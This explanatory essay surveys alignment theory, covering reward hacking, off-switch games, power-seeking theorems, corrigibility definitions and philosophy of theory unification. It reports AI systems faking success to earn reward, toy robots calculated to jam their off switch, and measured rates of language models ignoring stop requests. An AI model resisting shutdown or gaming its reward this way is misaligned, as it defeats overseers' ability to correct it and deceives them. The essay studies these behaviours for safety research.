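# Is AI alignment theory consolidating into general frameworks or fragmenting into local formalisms?

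## What alignment theory is and what consolidation would mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match what people want. Alignment theory is the part of alignment research that states definitions and proves results about AI agents, rather than running experiments on them. Researchers use it to study why an agent might pursue the wrong goal or resist correction, and what would prevent this. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, lists nine agendas under theory, several of which aim to develop their own mathematics.

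Counting research agendas is not enough to determine whether alignment theory is consolidating. Agendas with different vocabularies may share the same mathematics, and researchers may use a single word, such as "corrigibility" (an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown), for conflicting theories.

### A robot, a proxy and an off switch

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. Suppose the robot earns points only for cleaning the attic. Its score is then a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. Raising the score can therefore leave the owner worse off, which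 is roughly what reward hacking means.

The weakness extends beyond toy robots. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that was learning from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead held the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and its supervisors rewarded it. Developers still train today's large models on signals that only approximate human intent, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a structural vulnerability that the main training methods share.

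Now give the owner an off switch. The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the robot is on, the robot is off), a set of actions (clean, do nothing, jam the switch), a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

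J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and one point a day for cleaning the attic, a robot that runs forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. "Off" is a terminal state, which the robot cannot leave and in which it earns nothing. If there is an even chance that the owner presses the switch at the end of the first day, and no chance of it later, a robot that cleans and leaves the switch alone can expect 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 points. A robot that spends the first day jamming the switch gets nothing that day and 9 points afterwards. Jamming the switch therefore earns more, even though the model includes nothing like a fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" from Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors.

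An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) gives the classical reason for modelling agents this way, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). It applies if an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no cycles in its preferences, does not reverse them abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and keeps its ranking of two lotteries when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Then there is some utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem does not specify which function. Levine also warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective goal,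 especially in conditions unlike those of training. So a proof about reward maximizers does not automatically apply to every system trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### What "all" and "most" cover

A theorem's conclusion can depend heavily on which policies it covers. Suppose the owner now rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, this proxy is safe, because no change of rooms raises the score while lowering the benefit to the owner. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy is no longer safe. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, averages half a point both on the proxy and in benefit to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and provides a benefit of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the coin-toss policy therefore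 raises the score while lowering the benefit.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if every randomized policy is available, a proxy avoids all such reversals only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. A proxy fails this test if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, but the proof does not establish how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse.

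Theorems about "most" goals work by counting. For example, if a robot can end up permanently in the attic, in the kitchen or switched off, there are six ways to assign long-run rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, a robot that maximizes its average reward stays on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They say one option beats another for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as the second.

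Every rearrangement counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent acts on its own values and not on permutations of them. A robot that values "off" most will therefore go there even if four out of six rearrangements would lead it elsewhere. Thorstad is right that such a majority doesn't predict what an agent will do. A prediction also requires a premise about which goals training tends to produce.

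### Four things a formal result can do

The simplest contribution is a definition. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A definition cannot be false, but it can be a bad one if it groups harmless cases with dangerous ones or misses the cases people worry about.

A second use is to prove that a problem arises. Turner and colleagues prove that in many Markov decision processes (MDPs) where shutdown is a terminal state, most reward functions make it optimal on average to avoid that state. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expected the result to extend to learned, imperfect policies but had not proved it.

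A result can also show that a remedy works. "The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that does not know how much its planned action is worth to the human. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot asks first, and the human knows the true value and blocks only the bad action, the expected value is 6. The paper proves more generally that if the human is rational, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good or bad strictly prefers to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

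The result depends on both premises. If the human judges correctly with probability *p*, asking first is worth 10*p* − 4, which drops below 2 once *p* is under 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human of limited rationality and finds that the robot will then keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The robot's starting beliefs matter too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Ryan Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can remain incorrigible even within the framework meant to prevent this. Theorems about remedies normally need many premises. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a proof that giving an AI the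 goal of shutting itself down would prevent dangerous systems from ever existing, but the proof assumes that developers anticipate every dangerous capability, that capabilities grow without large jumps, and that people do not push ahead after a shutdown.

Finally, a proof can establish that a certain kind of remedy doesn't exist. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about proxies is one example, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of others, including proofs that no method of combining many people's preferences meets several natural fairness conditions at once. Each proof rules out only the kind of remedy it covers. Skalse and colleagues also show, for example, that a non-trivial safe proxy does exist for any finite set of policies. In practice, designers can often use an impossibility theorem to identify which assumption they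 should give up.

### Four ways a theory can develop

Consolidation, in the plainest sense, happens when an older result becomes a special case of a newer one. Turner and colleagues' earlier theorems concern optimal agents in finite MDPs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops both restrictions and derives similar power-seeking tendencies for a wide range of decision procedures, provided changing some parameter can redirect them towards other outcomes. A restatement in new vocabulary can look like consolidation, and it takes six tests to tell the two apart.

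It may also be possible to translate separate theories into one another. Levine compares the utility maximizer with the "active predictor" of theoretical neuroscience, whose goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations it would like to receive. If we define utility as the sum of log *g* over those observations, part of the predictor's objective becomes ordinary expected utility. But the predictor also values gaining information directly, and the utility maximizer has no matching term. Even a partial translation like this is useful, because it shows where the theories differ.

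*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) attempts something similar for whole safety proposals, drawing each as a graph of what an agent decides, observes and values. Drawn this way, two schemes for learning a person's preferences look closely related. In one, human feedback trains a model of the reward, and in the other, the agent infers the reward by watching a human act. The graphs also show that the schemes differ in whether the agent sees its rewards, which it never does in the second.

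Other theories remain separate because they answer different questions. Levine's survey contains a theorem about when two programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate, and another about how much of an agent's model of the world an observer can recover from the agent's choices. It isn't a problem that neither theorem implies the other.

Finally, theories may make incompatible assumptions about the same question, as they do with reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the 2022 definition as too restrictive because almost no useful proxy could count as unhackable under it. It seeks a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true goal. The two definitions can give opposite answers about whether a particular proxy invites reward hacking.

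It is not always clear whether two formalisms ask different questions or make conflicting assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares three versions of one problem. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that, among other things, do not deceive and do repair broken safety measures. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, and that it try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing. These two versions differ mostly in scope. But the 2026 paper disagrees with Thornley's version about what good behaviour is, because it drops the ban on causing shutdown on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage it.

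Fragmentation is harmful only when formalisms rest on conflicting assumptions. A generalization keeps the old result, a translation lets a proof in one formalism be used in another, and separate questions give newcomers little more than extra reading. When assumptions conflict, every theorem may be correct given its premises, so neither side can refute the other by proving more theorems, and their results do not build on each other. Resolving the conflict requires finding out which premises fit real systems. Alignment researchers disagree about how often the field is in this position. Some call it pre-paradigmatic, a term derived from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field without agreed questions, methods and standards of success.

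Whether alignment theory is consolidating affects how far anyone should trust a proof outside the model it came from. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that solving narrow problems under restricted conditions does not yield general guarantees. A remedy proved to work in a simple model therefore has no guarantee beyond it until someone extends the proof or shows that its premises hold elsewhere. An impossibility proved in a simple model still refutes any remedy claimed to work everywhere, because that claim covers the simple model too.

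Current AI agents are neither optimal policies in small MDPs nor rational players in a two-move game. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, cite the theoretical work as grounds for expecting resistance to shutdown, and then measure it. They inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions, running 63,000 tests across seven models, and gave the models a way to verify who had sent the request. Overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. On that set, 22% of the non-compliant responses put the task first, much as the cleaning robot would, while 39% called the request suspicious, a reason with no counterpart in the robot's MDP. The theorems about "most" reward functions gave grounds to look for resistance, but they could not have predicted these rates.

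### Chronology, 2008 to 2026

- 2008–2014, informal arguments: Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008); Nick Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014).
- 2015–2016: Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* (2015); Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the off-switch game (2016).
- 2018–2019: Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018); Everitt and colleagues on causal influence diagrams (2019); the first version of the power-seeking theorems by Turner and colleagues (2019, published 2021).
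- 2022: Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking; *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.
- 2023–2025: Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár on power-seeking in trained agents (2023); *Correlated Proxies* (2024); Thornley on the shutdown problem (2024); *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).
- 2026: *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March); *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) (May); *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and Thorstad on instrumental convergence (June); Levine's survey (September).

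## How to tell a generalization from a renaming

Besides yielding an older result as a special case, a generalization settles cases that the older result could not. A renaming restates the old result in terms that anyone can translate back without loss, and it proves nothing new. In both cases the old theorem follows from the new paper. The six tests for telling them apart are:

- Recovery: the old result follows from the new theory. This fails if the derivation needs an extra premise that is really the old result in disguise.
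- Reach: the new theory settles a case that the old theory left open. This fails if every example in the new paper already had an answer.
- Asymmetry: the old theory cannot express the new one. This fails if a dictionary translates every statement in both directions.
- Exclusion: the new theory rules something out. This fails if nobody can name an agent or an outcome that would contradict it.
- Correction: the new theory exposes an error or a hidden assumption in the old one. This fails if the old result survives under exactly the conditions its authors gave.
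- Use: people other than the inventors prove or predict something with the theory. This fails if, after some years, other researchers only cite it.

A generalization has to pass the recovery, reach and asymmetry tests. A theory that fails the exclusion test is empty. Correction and use are signs of value, but a sound generalization may lack them, especially if it is recent.

### Rewards that differ only in name

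Suppose a robot has a free hour. Cleaning the attic earns 3 points. Cleaning the kitchen earns 10 points if guests are coming and 0 if they aren't, and the probability that they are coming is 0.2. Standing still earns 0. The expected rewards are 3, 2 and 0.

If we replace the reward R with 2R + 5, the attic is worth 11, the kitchen 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9, and standing still 5. The order can't change, because the expected value of 2R + 5 is always twice the expected value of R, plus 5. Randomized policies also keep their places in the order. Tossing a coin between the attic and the kitchen was worth 2.5 and is now worth 10, still halfway between the two rooms.

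Regret works the same way if it means the shortfall from the best policy's expected reward. The attic has a regret of 0, the kitchen 1 and standing still 3, so a robot that minimizes regret behaves like one that maximizes reward. Every theorem about expected reward can be restated in terms of this regret. The restated theorems would pass the recovery test but fail the reach and asymmetry tests, because subtracting each regret from 3 gives the original expected rewards.

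A slightly different definition of regret does produce a new theory. The robot could instead pick the room with the smaller worst-case regret. The attic scores 7 points less than the kitchen if guests come, and the kitchen scores 3 points less than the attic if they don't. Under this rule the robot picks the kitchen, although the attic has the higher expected reward, so no change of units can turn this rule into maximizing expected reward.

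Even replacing a reward R with 2R + 5 can change what an agent does. Suppose the robot that can spend its first day jamming its off switch now faces a 5% chance, rather than 50%, that the owner will press it. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55 and jamming it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. If 2R + 5 applies every day, including days when the robot is off, the values become 69.1 and 68, and the robot still leaves the switch alone. But if the robot collects the extra 5 points only while it is on, the values become 66.85 and 68, and it jams the switch. Anyone who calls a change of reward "just a rescaling" therefore has to check how it applies in every state, including the terminal ones.

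### Why deriving the old result is not enough

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of recovery in the mid-twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes it, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. If the theories use different terms, the derivation also needs bridge laws to connect them, such as a law linking the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules. Nagel thought the bridge laws in any non-trivial reduction should be hypotheses that evidence could refute. A similar problem arises in mathematics. An author who is free to define "corrigible" in a new theory can pick whichever definition makes the old theorem come out true, so the definition needs some support of its own.

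Derivation alone is a very weak test of reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that if derivation were enough, every theory would reduce to itself and to any inconsistent theory, because every theory follows from itself and from a contradiction. Two theories could also reduce to each other, although a reduction should run in only one direction. The asymmetry test rules out self-derivation and mutual derivation, and the exclusion test rules out derivation from a contradiction. Nagel also asked that the new theory suggest ways to develop the old science, and that it add to or correct the old science's laws. The tests of use and correction come from these requirements.

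A theory that corrects another contradicts it, which makes it puzzling how the new theory can recover the old one. Galileo's law gives falling bodies near the ground a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it is about 0.003% weaker 100 metres up and more than a tenth weaker at 400 kilometres. Strictly, Galileo's law doesn't follow from Newton's theory. Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that the new theory should yield a corrected version of the old one that stays close to it, and should also explain why the old theory went wrong and why it worked as well as it did. Newton's theory does this, and it can also be used to calculate the height at which Galileo's law stops being accurate enough for a given purpose.

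The proxy reward for the attic and the bedroom illustrates a small correction of this kind. It stops being safe once the robot can choose at random, so anyone who had proved it safe by comparing rooms would have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the robot never does.

In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a looser standard, which requires only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained and predict more from less data. The oxygen theory of combustion meets this standard relative to the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. But the laws of phlogiston don't follow from the oxygen theory, even approximately, so chemists who accepted the oxygen theory had no reason to keep using them. Such a replacement can be progress, but it should not count as consolidation because it doesn't preserve the older theorems.

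### What counts as explaining more

Reach comes from a different argument, in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, where Friedman (1974) asks why deriving the behaviour of gases from the mechanics of molecules helps anyone to understand gases. If the theory yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, physicists would have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same mechanics also accounts for how fast gases diffuse (Graham's law), their heat capacities, and the motion of planets and falling bodies, so a single set of laws replaces a long list of separate facts.

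The obvious way to fake a generalization is to join the old laws with "and". The conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law and Graham's law implies both without explaining either. Counting laws won't detect this, because logicians can write any one law as two or any two as one. Friedman instead counts only the parts that people could accept on separate grounds. The conjunction still counts as two laws, since evidence for one part is not evidence for the other. Friedman admits to having little to say about what makes grounds separate, which is a real gap, but the idea is clear enough to use. A paper that defines power-seeking, corrigibility and reward hacking in one notation, and then adds a separate assumption to get each theorem, has combined three theories without unifying them.

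How much new machinery a formalism adds also matters. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) summarizes Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert's account of unification, in which each basic hypothesis a theory adds counts against it and each fact it no longer has to take as basic counts in its favor. A hypothesis that explains only one fact reduces unification overall. By this standard, a formalism with five new definitions that recovers one known theorem leaves the field less unified than before.

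Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, instead counted patterns of argument. In Gijsbers's summary, a set of patterns unifies more if it yields many conclusions from few patterns, provided the patterns are stringent. Stringency matters because a pattern such as "α, therefore α" yields every accepted statement without explaining any of them. Kitcher tried to exclude such cases with a formal rule that counts a unification as spurious if loosening the instructions for filling in the pattern would let it produce any sentence at all.

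Gijsbers shows that the rule fails in both directions. It rejects good reasoning, such as explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. It also accepts the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", which can't produce just any sentence but still explains nothing. The pattern's conclusions do exclude things, since an object bigger than the moon can't be a teacup, but it lacks reach because each conclusion only repeats its premise. A theory can therefore pass the exclusion test and still be worthless, so the six tests have to be used together.

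### Shared mathematics without a shared cause

A derivation can be correct without explaining why something happens. Given the position of the sun, you can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from its shadow, but only the pole explains the shadow. Gijsbers argues from cases like this that unification is not sufficient for explanation.

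Morrison (2000), in *Unifying Scientific Theories*, argues from the history of physics and biology that unifying and explaining often have little to do with each other. James Clerk Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism together, but the electric and magnetic fields remain separate quantities in them. Morrison calls a unity "synthetic" when one framework describes two kinds of phenomena and "reductive" when the two turn out to be the same kind. On this view, giving the two fields a joint name was only a change in wording until Albert Einstein in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski in 1908 showed that whether a field appears electric or magnetic depends on how the observer is moving.

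Morrison's critics also have a point. *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a review of the book, notes that Morrison elsewhere credits Maxwell with both kinds of unity. It attributes much of the disagreement with Friedman to an ambiguity in what "explanation" means, since Morrison expects an explanation to supply a mechanism and Friedman expects it to reduce the number of unexplained facts. *Explanatory Unification and the Early Synthesis* (Plutynski 2005) disputes one of the biological cases. The geneticists R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright agreed on mathematics that combined Darwin's selection with Mendel's genetics, but disagreed about how adaptation mostly happens. Morrison sees this as unity without explanation. Plutynski replies that mathematics can explain why something must happen whatever the mechanism. For example, chance outweighs selection in a very small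 population for the same reason that ten tosses of a biased coin reveal the bias less reliably than a hundred.

Plutynski's view fits alignment theory better, because most proofs in the field concern what must follow from certain premises. The calculation for the robot with the off switch explains the jamming without describing the robot's circuits. But Morrison's warning still applies when someone infers a common cause from a common notation. Two failures of AI systems may both be modeled as MDPs and still need different repairs. To show that one repair could fix both, researchers would need a theorem deriving both failures from a single condition, and evidence that real systems meet that condition.

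Unification alone didn't win acceptance for Maxwell's theory either. According to the review, the theory was accepted only after Heinrich Hertz's experiments of 1887 confirmed that free electromagnetic waves exist. This is the most demanding form of the use test, in which someone who wasn't involved in the original work checks a prediction. A theorem published last month can't have passed it yet, which doesn't count against the theorem.

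### When an equivalence is a discovery

If two theories can each be derived from the other, neither generalizes the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of unifying sciences. Translation shows that one language can express all their truths, while derivation shows that one set of basic principles is enough.

Philosophers who study theoretical equivalence, including Clark Glymour, have tried to say exactly when a translation loses nothing. A common criterion requires definitions in both directions that undo each other. For example, we can define *x* < *y* as "*x* ≤ *y* and *x* ≠ *y*", and define *x* ≤ *y* as "*x* < *y* or *x* = *y*". Translating a statement there and back returns an equivalent statement, but the translation isn't a discovery.

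One equivalence in the theory of computation was a generalization rather than a renaming. In the 1930s, several mathematicians wanted an exact definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which every calculation consists of applying functions and substituting their arguments. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the general recursive functions with systems of equations. Alan Turing imagined a machine, modelled on a clerk working with pencil and paper, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that the three definitions describe the same functions.

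By the asymmetry test, none of the three definitions generalizes the others. Mathematicians still took their agreement as evidence that computability is a real concept and not a by-product of notation. It was good evidence because the definitions started from different ideas and might have disagreed. An earlier natural candidate, the primitive recursive functions, did fall short. These functions need only loops whose length is known before they start, and in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that a person could calculate by hand but that lies outside this class. The agreement isn't proof, because all three definitions share assumptions that could be wrong, such as that a calculation proceeds in separate, finite steps. Gödel doubted Church's proposal and accepted the idea only after Turing analyzed how a person calculates.

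The main difference with 2R + 5 is that the two rewards could never have disagreed, because the second was made from the first. An equivalence counts as consolidation when people set up the definitions independently, the proof that they agree could have failed, and theorems can then move from one side to the other. For example, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop, and the translation extends this result to lambda-calculus programs without a separate proof.

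Sometimes a translation is valuable because it makes new results easy to prove. Coordinates turn geometric constructions with a straightedge and compass into arithmetic with square roots. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel used this to prove that no such construction can double the volume of a given cube, which settled a problem from ancient Greece.

Two formalisms are duplicates when one can be translated into the other but the translation yields no new results. This happens when one group rewrites another's definition, or when two groups prove the same theorem because neither has read the other's work. Pointing out the duplication is still worthwhile because it can keep others from proving the theorem again.

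Equivalence also depends on the question. One-tape and two-tape Turing machines can compute the same functions, so they are interchangeable for someone asking what is computable. They differ for someone asking how long a computation takes, because checking whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards takes on the order of *n*² steps with one tape but only about *n* with two.

### One word for several concepts, several words for one

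Misleading names can make a field look more unified or more fragmented than it is. In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 another psychologist, Truman Kelley, added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which tests of the time measured in largely the same way.

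"Outer alignment" is an example of jingle. It is roughly the problem of giving a training process the right objective, but researchers have defined it in conflicting ways. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is trying to do what people want. Another definition, which suits experimenters better, requires only that none of the feedback on the actual training data was wrong.

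If the claw that learned to block the camera had instead really grasped the ball throughout training, its supervisors would have been right to approve. There would then be no outer alignment problem by the experimenters' definition, which requires incorrect feedback, but there would still be one by Hubinger's, because blocking the camera to fake a grasp would have earned just as much approval.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, treats the objective, the data and the prior assumptions as one package. He considers the package right only if its optimum is what people want in all possible situations. Suppose a robot gets correct rewards for cleaning dirty rooms, but every dirty room in training has a blue door, and the robot learns to look for blue doors. By Wentworth's standard, the developers chose the wrong training objective even though the feedback was correct.

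The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Nobody can run an experiment with unlimited data, so Hubinger's definition is mainly useful for judging proposals on paper. Experimenters can check whether feedback was wrong, but they learn little from this about why a model misbehaves. The differences cause problems when someone proves a result under one definition and someone else applies it under another. The quickest way to check whether two definitions describe different concepts is to apply both to the same system and see if the results differ.

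One example of jangle is "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL), a game in which a machine helps a human whose goals only the human knows. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on an alignment forum, notes that more recent papers call the same thing "assistance games". The name changed because, in game theory, "cooperative" already described games in which players can make binding agreements. The new name avoids that jingle, but the old one is still in use, so the game now has two names. The post, for instance, keeps "CIRL" because the forum's readers know it. A reader who searches for only one name will miss part of the literature, and anyone counting formalisms by name will count this one twice.

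### The price of generality

One objection to ranking theories by how much they cover is that a framework that fits every possible outcome makes no predictions. MDPs are an example. For any policy, even walking into the same wall every morning, we can define a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and 0 for any other action, which makes the policy optimal. The bare claim that an agent "maximizes some reward" therefore excludes no behaviour.

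The objection is right about such frameworks, which is why exclusion is a separate test from reach. But a theory can be broad and still exclude a great deal. Newton's mechanics covers planets and falling apples, and it rules out a body that speeds up with no force on it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to lotteries over any outcomes, but no utility function fits an agent with cyclic preferences. Kemeny and Oppenheim's idea of predicting more from less data suggests a practical check of how much the theorist has to put in by hand for each new case. If a reward has to be fitted separately to every agent, the framework describes their behaviour without predicting it.

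Even if a generalization passes the tests, a theorem that covers more systems usually proves less about each one, so someone building a particular system may prefer the narrower result. In *Why Pursue Unification?*, Harp and Khalifa deny that scientists should pursue unified theories wherever possible, partly because of how scientific communities divide their work. A local formalism can also remain useful after it has been generalized. Physicists still calculate with Newtonian gravity although general relativity is more accurate, and they use general relativity to work out when the simpler theory is safe to use.

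## Power-seeking theorems as a line of generalizations

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying operational, serve most final goals. Power-seeking means acting to keep or gain the ability to achieve many different goals, and it covers most of the means people have proposed. Since 2008, the case for both ideas has moved from informal argument to a series of theorems, several of which drop an assumption that an earlier one needed. These theorems are the most likely place to find alignment theory consolidating by generalization.

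### From drives to resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*). The argument assumes that the system pursues a goal and reasons well about consequences, but it assumes almost nothing about the goal or the system's surroundings. Nick Bostrom kept these assumptions in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and listed five convergent means: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Because these means would help with a wide range of goals and situations, Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Neither author gave a way of counting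 goals or situations, so nobody could prove or refute the claim as it stood.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares offered one of the first power-seeking theorems in 2016. Their model, as Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), divides the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in every region and decides how many resources to put there. Its utility is the sum of the regions' utilities over a finite number of steps. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns at least the resources the agent puts in, and sometimes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would provide resources to increase utility elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, the same result holds when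 the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose humans live in a region of 100 ones, and another region holds 100 zeros. The agent values each 1 in the other region at 1, and each 1 in the human region at *w*. If *w* is 0.5, destroying a 1 in the human region to create one in the other loses 0.5 and gains 1, so the agent destroys all the ones in the human region. If *w* is 2, it leaves them alone. Thorstad points out that designers would presumably choose *w*, and that the theorems give no reason to expect them to choose a low value.

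This model made the argument exact, but only for worlds with separate regions, additive utilities and a particular kind of rule for producing resources. It also contains no claim about "most" goals.

### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues kept the optimal agent but dropped the regions and resources. They count reward functions within orbits (all the rearrangements of one set of rewards) in any finite MDP.

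The proof compares what an agent can do after each of two actions, left and right. It assumes that the possibilities after going right include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after going left. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so within each orbit, at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left. Relatively few favor shutdown because a terminal state offers only one possibility.

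They also define power as a number. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, and E is an average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such reward. A robot that can move to either the attic or the kitchen and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

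Optimal agents don't always go where POWER is highest. Alexander Turner's first account of the theorems suggested roughly that they do, until Rohin Shah (later a co-author of the published paper) and Vanessa Kosoy noticed the mistake. Turner's correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, uses an example that Shah suggested, in which college leads to two careers, and trade school leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. For a very patient student, with random rewards as above, trade school has a POWER of 3/4 and college 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal in two cases out of three, because in those cases trade school only delays the best career.

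Turner knew of no errors in the proofs, but he withdrew his interpretation of one theorem as a general law that agents seek out the most powerful states. The published paper is more careful, cautioning that its main theorem for agents that maximize average reward is about where they tend to end up and doesn't establish which actions they take on the way.

Other readers objected that informal summaries left out the theorems' strict conditions. The theorems may not apply, for example, if the agent can undo an action or if its possible paths contain loops. This is a fair criticism of the summaries, but the limit on reversible actions makes sense. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, a patient agent has nearly the same POWER in both. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The theorems are therefore mainly about irreversible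 choices, and shutdown is usually modelled as one. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make the necessary symmetries hard to find.

### Dropping optimality

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, another co-author of the 2021 paper, removed the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their main example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only outcomes, and assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to them in every possible way:

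| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six rows. In each of the two rows that favour death, swapping death's utility with that of either the apple or the cherry gives a row that favours survival. These swaps produce four different rows.

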